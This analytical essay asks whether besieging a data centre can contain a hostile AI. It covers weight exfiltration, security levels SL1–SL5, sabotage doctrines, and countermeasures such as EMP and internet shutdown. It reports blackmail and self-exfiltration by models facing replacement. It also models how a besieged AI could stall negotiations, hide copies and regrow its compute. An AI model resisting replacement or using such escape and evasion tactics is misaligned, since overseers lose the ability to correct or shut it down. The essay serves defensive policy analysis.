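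Language models could diverge faster than emulations. A scanned brain would keep the person's goals, whereas a language model gets many of its goals from its instructions and state. If someone outside has the weights but no record of the besieged instances' project, new instances might be used for unrelated work, such as answering tax questions. The besieged instances would then have lost everything they were working for, even though the model had survived. For the project to continue, they need to get their instructions out as well, as Palisade's agents did by passing the prompt to each new copy.

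The outside copy also needs machines to run on. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tie the danger largely to computer security. They think emulation would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computing time, but could destabilise world politics if that time were easy to steal. Easy theft would also give a besieged AI less reason to surrender, because it could expect an outside copy to find somewhere to run.

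### How language models respond to replacement

Experiments on language models give some evidence about what they act to protect, but it points in different directions.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails saying that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic designed the scenario so that the model could only accept replacement or attempt blackmail. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new AI shared its values and was more capable. An agent that cared only about outcomes should have welcomed such a replacement.

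In the experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus often took its own weights when it had the chance. This fits a concern for outcomes better than a concern for the instance's own survival, because copying the weights would not have kept the instance running. It would have preserved a version of the model that Anthropic had not retrained to comply with harmful requests. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also set up programs to send information to the others after their own runs had finished, though this may only have been an efficient way to work on a shared task.

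A model's statements about its own deletion are weaker evidence than its behavior. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who fear death and fictional robots that resist being switched off. Developers also train models to answer questions about themselves in particular ways. During a siege, the AI would also have a reason to mislead. It may claim not to care about destruction so that the besieger stops making threats, or claim to be terrified to get better terms.

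Behaviour in tests can also mislead, because a model that seems ready to accept shutdown in a laboratory might resist in a siege. In a June 2025 follow-up to the blackmail experiment, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real. It attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

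If the developer cooperates, the besieger can run its own copies of the model through hundreds of staged sieges and see which offers they accept, which it could not do with a human garrison. Shulman proposes similar testing to check the loyalty of emulations before copying them. However, the test copies would lack the state of the besieged instances, and they might realise that the siege was staged.

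### What the besieger can threaten or offer

Suppose that an instance cares only about finishing a project and believes there is a probability *p* that an outside copy will finish it. The besieger will destroy the site unless the instance reveals where the other copies are. In return for this information, the besieger offers to let part of the project go ahead, worth a fraction *v* of the whole. If the instance refuses, it can expect *p*. If it accepts, it gets *v*, assuming that the besieger keeps its word and then eliminates the other copies. It should therefore refuse whenever:

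*p* > *v*

If the instance is 90% sure that a copy will finish the work, the besieger would have to concede more than 90% of the project to give it a reason to surrender. If the instance is only 10% sure, a little over 10% would be enough.

The instance has more reason to surrender if the besieger asks only for the building. Giving it up may do the outside copy no harm, so the instance could do so in return for even a small concession. The besieger would avoid an assault and the deaths it would cause, but the AI would still exist elsewhere.

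The following table assumes that a copy of the weights exists outside and that the instance knows this.

| What the instance values | Force of a threat to destroy the site | Value of an offer to preserve the weights | What might persuade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outcome that an outside copy will pursue | weak | very little | a concession on the outcome |
| An outcome that no outside copy will pursue | strong | very little | letting it finish part of the work |
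| Its own continuation | strong | very little | keeping this instance running |
| State that nobody has backed up | strong | very little | saving the state |
| The survival of its weights | weak | very little | a threat to the outside copy |

An offer to preserve the weights would matter a great deal to an instance that valued them and had no copy outside. But the besieger may be offering something already promised. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. An instance that has shut down also can't check whether the besieger keeps its promise. Any outside copies might learn that it was broken, however, and refuse to deal with that besieger again. A besieger could likewise refuse to negotiate with any copy after one had broken an agreement, just as Hanson suggested in 1994 that lenders could refuse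 to lend to any copy of a person if one copy deliberately defaulted.

Besiegers might threaten a copy with pain or capture as well as destruction. In a debate with Hanson published by Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why the owners of emulations would not use pain or the threat of sudden death to make them work. A threat of pain requires a victim that can suffer, and nobody knows whether a language model can. Capture may be a more serious threat. Hanson expected emulations to fear that thieves would copy them and torture the copies into working as slaves, and he imagined artificial skulls that destroyed themselves if anyone broke in. A besieged AI might erase its weights and records before the troops reached them. This would remove the copy at that site but also destroy evidence of where the others were.

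#### Turning one instance against the rest

Besiegers of people often look for a traitor who will open a gate. If each of 500 defenders independently has a 1% chance of accepting a bribe, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3%. If the defenders are 500 instances that always make the same choice because they run on the same weights, the chance is 1%. For real instances, the chance would be somewhere in between, because they have different histories and their output is partly random. The besieger should be more likely to find a traitor by approaching instances that have spent a long time on separate tasks than by making the same offer to 500 fresh copies.

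#### Holding out to buy time

An instance that expects to lose the building may still hold out to give other copies time to find machines, move to another country or finish their work. It can stall by negotiating with no intention of agreeing, as al-Qaeda appears to have done at Tora Bora. A twelve-hour ceasefire like the one there would allow the model of 1.05 trillion parameters to be sent out five times at 1 gigabit per second.

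The besieger should therefore cut the data links before negotiating and leave only a narrow channel for messages. Shulman suggests something similar for inspectors from rival groups of emulations, who would send only short, public messages so that they could not hide codes in them. If a working copy is already outside, the besieged AI still has an incentive to stall after the links are cut, but a deadline would limit how much time it could gain for that copy.

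### An instance that doesn't know whether a copy survives

Once the links are down, the instance may not know whether any copy is left. Its owner may never have told it about the backups, and an operator may have switched off a copy that was running last week. If the instance thinks a surviving copy is unlikely, it is in roughly the position of a human garrison. Destroying the site would probably end everything it is working for, so the besieger's threats regain most of their force.

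The besieger would like to convince the instance that every other copy is gone. But the besieger would claim this whether or not it was true, and it controls all the evidence the instance can see. Hanson predicts that emulations in unusual situations would suspect they were in a simulation. A language model surrounded by troops would have good reason to suspect the same, because researchers have repeatedly placed models in invented scenarios about their own replacement. If the model decides the siege is a test, it may ignore the threats, or it may surrender because it thinks the testers want it to.

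Uncertainty about whether other copies survive makes an instance more likely to surrender, but its surrender is then weaker evidence that no others remain. An instance that gives up because it believes it is the last copy may be wrong, so the besieger would still have to search for others.

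## What seizing or destroying one site still achieves

If the besieged AI is a small service, a copy on one or two servers elsewhere could take over all its work, and the siege would change nothing. But an AI that fills a whole data centre would need a similar-sized data centre ready to take over, and even Yandex seems to have had only enough spare capacity to cover the loss of one site.

### What a site holds besides the weights

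A besieged data centre with 200,000 chips could run 700,000 instances at once, at the Kimi K3 rate of 56 instances for every 16 chips. Someone who carries the weights out on a drive gets the same model but none of the chips.

The chips also allow the AI, or whoever controls it, to train successors. A training run that takes 90 days on 200,000 chips would take 36,000 days, or nearly 99 years, on 500. Training a smaller model is more realistic. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 chips, so 500 similar chips could train it in seven or eight times as long. Better harnesses and some extra training could still improve the copy outside, but losing the big site would make it very hard to build a much stronger model.

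The siege also stops any work whose state nobody has saved elsewhere, which could be months of work if only the weights got out.

Some sites may hold robots, laboratories or a factory, which an AI can't copy to another city as it can copy itself. This equipment could matter more than the chips. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, assumes that an AI able to threaten humanity's existence could keep itself running without human maintainers. If one factory made that possible, capturing it would make the AI depend on technicians, landlords, power companies and other people again. The besieger could then look for those people and persuade them to stop helping.

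Finally, the site may hold evidence about where other copies went, including records of outgoing data, passwords, payments to cloud companies and the addresses of other machines. Bombing the building may destroy this evidence. Cutting the power can also lose some of it, because a computer's working memory empties when it switches off, and that memory may hold the keys to encrypted drives. But leaving the power on gives the AI time to erase its records. A besieger who mainly wants evidence should cut the data links and rush the building, while one who mainly wants to stop the AI should cut the power first.

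### How quickly a data centre runs down

Assumption 3, that what is inside a besieged place runs down, holds more strongly for a large data centre than for almost any human garrison.

A server of eight chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so 200,000 chips draw about 250 megawatts, more than twice the capacity of the three Yandex sites that Ukraine hit. If the besieger cuts the mains supply, batteries typically last a few minutes and then diesel generators take over. A generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so the site would need about 1.5 million litres a day, or 50 tanker lorries carrying 30,000 litres each. Data centres often store only a few days' fuel, whereas the fighters under Rafah held out for weeks on very little food and water.

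A besieger who can stop the pumps or the water supply may not have to wait for the fuel to run out. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and without cooling they slow down and then shut off within minutes, which prevents damage.

The AI could ration its fuel by switching off most of the machines. Enough fuel to run all 200,000 chips for two days could run 2,000 of them for up to 200 days, if the cooling and other equipment could be scaled down equally. Those 2,000 chips could run about 7,000 instances. The siege would cut the AI's activity at the site by 99% almost at once, but the last 1% could continue for more than six months. A site with its own solar panels or a nuclear reactor could last much longer, so the besieger might have to storm or bomb it.

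Unlike a person who starves to death, an AI that runs out of power can start again when the power comes back, because its weights stay on the drives. The besieger therefore has to remove or destroy the drives before leaving.

### An example with 500 chips outside

In a hypothetical case, a hostile AI runs on 200,000 chips at one site and on 500 more scattered elsewhere. If troops capture the site, the AI loses 99.75% of its computing power but still runs on the other 500 chips.

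If the AI can then keep doubling its computing power at a steady rate, it gets back to its former size after:

recovery time = doubling time × log₂(chips before ÷ chips left)

Here 200,500 ÷ 500 is 401, and the base-2 logarithm of 401 is about 8.6, so the AI needs about 8.6 doublings. At one doubling a month, it would take about nine months to recover. The table varies the doubling time and the number of chips outside.

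| Doubling time | 50 chips outside | 500 chips outside | 5,000 chips outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 5.5 months | 4 months | 2.5 months |
| One month | 12 months | 8.6 months | 5.4 months |
| Three months | 3 years | 2 years 2 months | 1 year 4 months |
| One year | 12 years | 8.6 years | 5.4 years |

If the AI doubles every month, seizing nine-tenths of the outside chips, which cuts the number from 500 to 50, gains the besieger a little over three months. Slowing the growth to one doubling every three months gains about 17 months. After taking the main site, the besieger might therefore do better to make new chips hard to get than to chase every machine the AI already has. It could track bulk chip sales, freeze the accounts that pay for the chips and ask cloud companies to check their customers.

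Assuming steady doubling is also generous to the AI. Going from 500 chips to 1,000 takes only 500 more, but the last doubling adds about 100,000 in one month. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, 500 chips cost $24,000 a day, which a successful fraudster might be able to pay. Renting 200,500 chips would cost $9.6 million a day, or about $3.5 billion a year. A hidden AI would need the income of a large company, or would have to steal so much computing time that the owners would probably notice.

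The electricity use might also reveal it, since few buildings can draw 250 megawatts. The AI could instead use 4,000 separate clusters of 50 chips, each drawing only about 60 kilowatts. These would be much harder to spot, but the slow links between them would make them poorly suited to training a large successor.

### Whether the remainder matters

In the example, the besieger has removed nearly all the AI's computing power. The AI may still be dangerous, depending on what it can do with the remaining 500 chips and whether anyone can stop it from getting more.

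At the rate measured for Kimi K3, about 350 chips could run 1,200 instances at once. METR found that many agents exchanging messages without permission during the attack on Hugging Face. The comparison is rough, because the models in that attack were different and may have needed more chips. But an AI that lost 99.75% of its computing power might still carry out a serious cyberattack. Other dangerous acts, such as helping someone make a weapon, might take only one instance.

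In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR examined how the remaining copies could grow, considering AI agents that copy themselves and acquire more computers outside human control. It found no decisive barrier to their growth and thought it would be impractical to shut down clusters the agents had hidden. It still gave this threat a lower priority than others.

Later evidence makes the start of this process look easier than it did in 2024. Palisade's agents have broken into servers and left working copies there, although the targets were deliberately weak. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is more reassuring, but only about agents hiding inside an AI company. Nobody can inspect every rented server and gaming computer in the world the way a company can inspect its own machines.

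A hidden AI would have an advantage over a human criminal group of the same size, because it would have few or no employees for police to arrest or persuade to talk. If it hired people online, they might not know who they were working for.

But most adults could learn to rent computers and pay the bills, so an AI could be good at surviving without being especially dangerous. Vermeer also points out that a rogue AI might have to scrounge for computing power on scattered devices and fight their defences to get it, while the people hunting it could use whole data centres. AI advances quickly, so by the time the remainder had regrown nine months later, its opponents might have much better models. Without a large site, it would struggle to train a better model of its own.

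The case for taking the site is therefore strongest when the AI needs many instances to do serious harm, such as hundreds of thousands designing a successor or running an army of robots. It is weaker when a few instances could do the worst of the harm.

### Attacking a project before the AI has spread

Governments might also attack a data centre to stop someone from building a dangerous AI. In a 2023 article for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an international moratorium on developing the most advanced AI. He wrote that participating countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

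The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang turned the idea into a theory of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, the United States and China would each threaten to sabotage any project of the other's that might upset the balance of power, giving both a reason to hold back. They could begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, then use physical strikes if those failed.

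These attacks target a project before a hostile AI has spread, which avoids much of the difficulty with copies. Until the developers have trained the model, there are no finished weights to steal. The developers also need an enormous number of chips, which are hard to hide. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He thinks this would take months, during which rivals could notice and disrupt it.

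MIRI also wants governments to be able to stop dangerous projects, but its *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that sabotage would probably only delay them. Developers save copies of a model throughout its training, so they can resume from the last good copy after an attack. Sabotage may also miss most of the hardware. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges for enriching uranium, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. If an attack disabled 11% of a project's chips, a 90-day training run would take about 101 days.

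In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. The writer had never seen sabotage, or even physical strikes, halt AI development in these games, but acknowledged that the sample was small. The results of a game also depend on what its designers and players believe sabotage can do.

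Repeated strikes may slow a project without stopping it. Suppose the developers need 60 days to repair the site after each strike, and the attacker can strike every 90 days. The project then runs for 30 days out of every 90, so 90 days of training take about nine months. To stop the project altogether, the attacker would have to strike at least once every 60 days. Troops holding the site could prevent the repairs, but a government that is willing to bomb a data centre may not be able to put an army around one inside the United States or China.

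Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. The 2026 strikes suggest that rebuilding times vary widely, since Yandex recovered much faster than Amazon's Gulf regions. Neither case involved replacing a site built to train the most advanced models, which could take longer because few places have enough chips and power.

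Both critiques also express doubt that governments could make the threat believable. AI research advances gradually, so it's hard to say which step should trigger an attack. MIRI thinks waiting for fully automated research would leave almost no time to react. An attack could also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might rather risk American domination than attack.

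One defender of the proposal, replying under Wildeford and Delaney's post, argues that states can already watch and cripple any project that needs so much computing power in one place. If technical progress made such concentration unnecessary, governments could agree to keep their chips concentrated so that each side could still stop the other. The same commenter suggests that stealing a rival's weights is a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. That may be true between rival states, but if the danger is the AI itself, each theft creates another copy that somebody has to find.

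The disagreement is partly about whether delay is enough. MIRI doubts that the prospect of delay would deter a country that expected to dominate the world once it succeeded. But an attacker that needs six months to negotiate a treaty or improve its defences might still think the strike worthwhile. MIRI would prefer to act earlier, when a country is making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres, because both are easier to monitor than research progress.

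A siege achieves more during training than afterward. Capturing the site during training takes away the chips needed to finish the training. Once training ends, copies of the finished weights may already be elsewhere. A partly trained model can also be copied, but anyone who stole it would need another large site to finish training it.

### What eliminating every copy would take

If copies have spread around the world, the besieger needs a method that reaches all of them. Vermeer examines three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice: electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools. He considers only an extreme emergency, in which a rogue AI is spreading worldwide and threatens a catastrophe, and he excludes local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre.

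#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which causes voltage surges in wires and electronics below. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, so even a one-centimetre piece of metal could pick up 500 volts, enough to ruin some small electronic parts.

A windowless building with metal walls reduces the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage the pulse would do to real computers without setting one off. The pulse would be more likely to damage the electricity grid, which would stop many of the AI's machines but also the hospitals, water pumps and telephones that people need.

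A single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse exceeds three-quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for the start of a nuclear war and fire back.

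Vermeer concludes that the method may not be viable, and that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would be better if the targets were known. He also warns that the AI might restore itself from backups after people had crippled their own infrastructure. A backup on an unplugged drive in a metal cabinet would probably be among the most likely to survive.

#### Shutting down the internet

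Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to copy itself to new machines and for its copies in different places to work together. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it.

The internet consists of about 200,000 networks that constantly exchange announcements of the addresses they can reach. If the largest network operators all withdrew their announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of those operators are probably outside the United States, and the government would need to control nearly all of them at the same time. A capable AI might also find routes through smaller networks.

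Another option is to attack the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine headquartered in the United States and the rest in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer thinks this might be the more practical target. But stored copies of the records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could avoid lookups entirely by saving the numerical addresses it needed.

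The third option is to disconnect the cables and buildings through which the networks exchange data. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important cable groups would probably disrupt most internet traffic. But satellites and private connections would remain, and Vermeer thinks a complete physical shutdown could not be done quickly enough to be useful.

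A partial shutdown would do more to stop the weights from moving than to stop existing copies from cooperating, because a link that needs days to transfer the weights can carry messages between copies in minutes. None of these methods deletes the copies, so people would still have to find each one and organise the search without the internet.

#### AI tools

Vermeer also discusses two kinds of program that could spread from machine to machine to counter the rogue AI. What he calls "digital vermin" would use up computing power, leaving less for the rogue AI, while a "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them.

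Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two methods, but nobody has built them for this purpose. A hunter would need enough freedom to defeat a clever opponent while remaining under human control, and he suspects these requirements may be incompatible. If a hunter escaped control, people would have two rogue AIs to deal with.

Capturing the main site would help here. In the earlier example, the besieger could use the 200,000 captured chips to run hunters against an AI with 500 chips, an advantage of 400 to 1. Vermeer thinks an advantage in computing power might make up for the restrictions on a hunter, provided that more computing power makes an AI more capable. But even a very good hunter can't delete a backup on a disconnected drive.

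Vermeer concludes that existing methods probably would not reliably stop an AI that had spread around the world. He recommends preventing such a situation and agreeing on plans with other countries beforehand, so that many governments could act locally at the same time. One country might then shut down a data centre that another country could reach only with missiles.

#### RAND's exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how people reacted when they had to make such decisions in a game. RAND ran the same two-hour exercise four times in 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former American officials, and most of the rest were analysts. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president.

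At the start of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in game time, the participants learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control, which were spreading through computers worldwide and had begun to take over factories.

Participants found it hard to choose a response because they did not know who was responsible. They wanted to prepare for a wider conflict if China had attacked, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks if a rogue AI had done it. They looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres the attacker might have compromised.

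Once participants knew that AI agents were responsible, many said an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had already spread so far. The scenario assumed this spread, so the exercise is not evidence that real agents could achieve it. It does suggest that officials would be badly prepared if they did. Participants doubted that the government could shut down selected systems quickly, and noted that it would rely on the companies that owned the affected networks for information.

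Participants still wanted to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted to capture copies of the AI and study them, perhaps with help from AI companies. Isolating a data centre can keep a copy intact for study, if the AI doesn't erase it first. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted a plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down, and thought the United States lacked both the plan and the means to carry it out.

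## Conditions under which one site can still contain an AI

*Single-site containment* means that every working copy of an AI, and every backup that could become one, is at one site within the besieger's reach. When this is true, premise 3 of the argument against besieging an AI is false, and taking the site can eliminate the AI without a worldwide shutdown.

One way to contain an AI at a single site is to let no copy out. This works only if the owner never runs or stores the model elsewhere, the site strictly limits outgoing data from the start, and nobody helps a copy leave. Each condition blocks a different route, so a copy can get out if any of them fails.

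Surrounding one site can also contain an AI if copies outside are useless, either because the weights run only on particular chips inside the site or because nobody outside can get adequate hardware. Either condition is enough for as long as it lasts.

Finally, the danger may come from the AI's state or from equipment at the site. The siege would then remove what made the AI dangerous, even if the model survived elsewhere.

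### Security levels for weights

Most research on keeping weights in one place is about stopping thieves, but the same barriers would obstruct an AI that tried to copy itself out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with about 30 experts and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Example of a rule about the weights |
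|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | The company logs access to the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | The weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | The company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits outgoing data to, for example, 5% of the size of the weights per year |
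| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | The weights stay on a completely isolated network, which at most 50 GB may leave per month, or in sealed devices |

Lisa Thiergart co-leads the Security Level 5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI developers on reaching SL5, the highest level. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3. Ladish (2024) had made the same estimate in a February talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Both were informed guesses, and developers may have improved since.

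In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the task force's draft standard, aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that companies could already build SL5 data centres with proven technology if they accepted limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. These data centres would run finished models, so models would still need protection during training. RAND also recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes, which suggests that a working data centre is still some way off.

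Governments have only begun to write rules for AI data centres. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* found no security standard written specifically for them. In July 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, published a draft study of threats to these data centres, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The agenda for a NIST workshop (2026) includes talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework.

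### Copies that the owner made

The first condition holds only if the owner has never run the model or stored a backup at another site. Backups include the partly trained versions that developers save during training, if someone could finish training them.

One site usually can't contain a commercial model, because such models run in many data centres. Even a model that only the developer uses may have copies in several places. RAND expects that a company at Security Level 2 (SL2) may have untracked copies on its internal network, since researchers sometimes copy the weights to another server to work on them. In 2025 Thiergart said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops.

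Since the drone strikes of 2026, owners have also had good reason to keep backups elsewhere. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models, and storing all the copies in one building would put that promise at risk.

A developer could meet the highest security standard and still have copies of its AI at more than one site. Under the SL5 draft, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that are each confined to one facility. But a company may set up several enclaves at different facilities, each with its own copy. The standard is meant to prevent theft, and three well-guarded copies may be as safe from thieves as one. To contain an AI with three copies, a besieger would have to reach all three or persuade the company to switch off the ones it couldn't reach.

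The draft would help a besieger in one way, by banning direct network connections between enclaves. Large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. A developer that followed the standard would then probably train each model in one building.

Containing an AI at a single site is most likely to work when the model is still in training or has just finished, and the developer has not yet sent it anywhere else.

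### Limits on outgoing data

The second condition is that a limit on outgoing data has been in place since the weights were created and is strict enough to keep them on site. Such a limit suits weights because they are so large. As IAPS points out, nobody can memorise several terabytes of numbers or read them out over the phone.

RAND's example limit for SL4 lets data equal to 5% of the model's size leave each year. For the 1.05 TB model described earlier, that is 52.5 GB per year, so the full file would take 20 years to leave. But a thief might settle for a less precise version or only part of the model, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller than the file. At the same rate, a tenth of the file (105 GB) would take two years.

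RAND's SL5 limit of 50 GB per month allows 600 GB to leave per year, which is more than 5% of any model smaller than 12 TB. If the limit were the only protection, 105 GB could leave in about two months. SL5 also requires several people to review and approve anything that leaves the isolated network, so the limit is only a last resort. But a fixed limit protects a small model less well than a large one, so developers need to adjust it as they learn to make capable models smaller.

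Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how fast data can leave the site, so that the limit works even if nobody notices an attempt to get the weights out. OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environment in July, but an AI that escapes its software restrictions still cannot send data faster than the link physically allows.

A limit on outgoing data low enough to keep the weights from leaving would shut down a popular service. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text per day, or about 30 kilobytes. Ten million users would then receive 300 GB per day, so normal output would exceed the size of the 1.05 TB model within four days.

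The SL5 draft avoids this problem by focusing on AI that a developer uses internally to automate its own research. It assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave, and calls for other protections where this isn't true. Some of RAND's experts thought these limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

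At least one developer, Anthropic, says it already uses controls on outgoing bandwidth and a system that requires two people to authorise certain actions. Its May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 protections describes these measures as protection against non-state attackers, a less demanding goal than SL4 or SL5.

#### What can still get through

A limit on outgoing data that is low enough to keep an AI's weights from leaving the site may still let out its state. At 52.5 GB per year, the 2 GB of text from the 500 instances in the earlier example could leave in two weeks.

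The methods for building the model may be smaller still. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, notes that they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A besieger could therefore destroy every copy of the weights and later face a similar model trained by someone else, though that developer would still need the chips, data and time to train it.

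### People who could help

The third condition is that no one helps a copy leave. Network limits do not stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the site, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a major risk.

The main remedy is to give fewer people access. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows no more than 20 people to make copies of the weights. Some experts insisted on cutting the number of people with any access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

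Suppose that 20 people can each take out a copy and that each has an independent 0.5% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.995^20 = 9.5%

If removing a copy from the site requires two insiders to cooperate, the chance that at least two are willing is about 0.4%. Both RAND and the SL5 draft therefore require two people for the most sensitive actions. Under the draft, nobody may be alone in the rooms that hold the protected machines.

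However, the people may not be independent. A foreign intelligence service could recruit two colleagues, and an AI that works with the staff every day could try to persuade several of them. It could also trick them into helping, for example by asking them to approve sending a file that looks harmless. The draft calls for thorough background checks and continuous monitoring, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

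Thiergart describes advanced AIs as a new kind of insider, because they work inside the company's systems and may have goals of their own. The SL5 draft mentions this danger and notes that many defences against foreign states would also work against an AI, but its first version contains no measures designed specifically for a hostile AI.

An AI with an open network connection might be able to copy itself, so it would not be contained even if it had no human helpers. An accomplice outside can do little if no file has left the site and none can leave. The first three conditions therefore have to hold at the same time.

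### Weights that run only on particular chips

A developer can also make a copied file useless. The technique, called *confidential computing*, works roughly as follows:

1. A chip generates a secret key and keeps it in a protected area.
2. The developer stores the weights in a form that only this key can decrypt.
3. Before running a program, the chip checks that the developer has approved it.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area, runs the model and releases only its answers.

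Someone who copied the AI's encrypted file could not read it without a key. If every chip with a key were inside the besieged building, the siege would contain the AI no matter how many copies of the file existed elsewhere or who had helped to carry them out, provided that nobody could also obtain a key or a readable copy.

The protection has to start early. If the developer trained the model on ordinary machines, a readable copy may have left the site before anyone encrypted the weights. The protection also fails if the owner authorizes chips at a second site to run the model, or if someone breaks the chips' protection.

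RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, but in 2024 the versions for AI chips were immature and did not protect against physical attacks. Large gaps remained in 2026, according to the SL5 draft. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied partly on the security of the computer's main processor, and manufacturers still did not promise to protect the weights from someone with physical access to the machine. New security features take years to design into a chip, so a developer that wants them by 2029 has to involve the manufacturers now.

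RAND also proposed a stronger version for SL5, in which the weights would stay inside sealed devices that could never output them. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device.

Encryption can make it possible to contain an AI by besieging one site, even if there are backups elsewhere. Under RAND's SL5 rules, nobody can recover a lost key, so if the only keys are in the besieged chips, destroying those chips makes every backup permanently unreadable. A fire that destroyed the chips would have the same effect. An owner who wants to be able to recover from a fire will probably put authorised chips at a second site, and besieging the first site will then no longer contain the AI.

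### No adequate hardware outside

The hardware condition fails for the published models described earlier, because one or two servers can run them. It could hold for a much larger secret model, especially if governments tracked the few places with enough chips to run it.

A hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 10 TB at 8 bits per parameter and needs at least 125 chips with 80 GB of memory each. On newer chips with 192 GB, it needs 53. If someone also compresses it to 4 bits per parameter, it needs 27, which fit in four eight-chip servers. So a model that only a large company could run today might fit in a small company's server room next year.

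Even before then, somebody might split the AI across several sites and run it slowly, which could be enough for it to plan how to get better hardware.

A copy can also be stored on a drive, which costs almost nothing to keep, until chips are cheap enough for its owner to buy. A shortage of hardware outside the site therefore gives the besieger time to look for the drive, but it doesn't eliminate the backup.

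### Danger that does not come from the weights

Suppose thousands of people use a published model without trouble, but one group connects it to a laboratory and instructs it to design a weapon. Taking the laboratory could end that danger even though anyone can still download the model. A siege can also be enough if the danger comes from the AI's state, such as months of secret research stored only on the besieged machines.

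Containment can work if the AI's saved state exists only at the surrounded site, but state is easy to back up and quick to send, so a single message can break this condition. Copies outside the site may also be able to repeat the work. If 500 instances took 30 days to reach a dangerous result, another 500 could reach it in about the same time, or faster if someone told them which approaches had failed.

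Equipment is a more reliable reason to besiege one site, because replacing a factory takes money, workers and suppliers. A loyal human crew could eventually rebuild it, but the police would have a good chance of noticing.

To use this condition, the besieger has to know where the danger comes from. The besieger could test this by running the model in a secure laboratory without the instructions given to the besieged instances. If the model is dangerous there too, taking away the besieged instances' state and equipment will not be enough.

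### How containment weakens over time

Containment that is very likely to hold today may still fail within a year. If the chance that a copy leaves is *p* on each day, the chance that none has left after *T* days is:

(1 − *p*)^*T*

With a 1% chance each day, this falls to about 40% after 90 days.

| Chance that a copy leaves each day | No copy out after 30 days | After 90 days | After one year | After three years |
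|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 40% | 2.6% | almost 0% |
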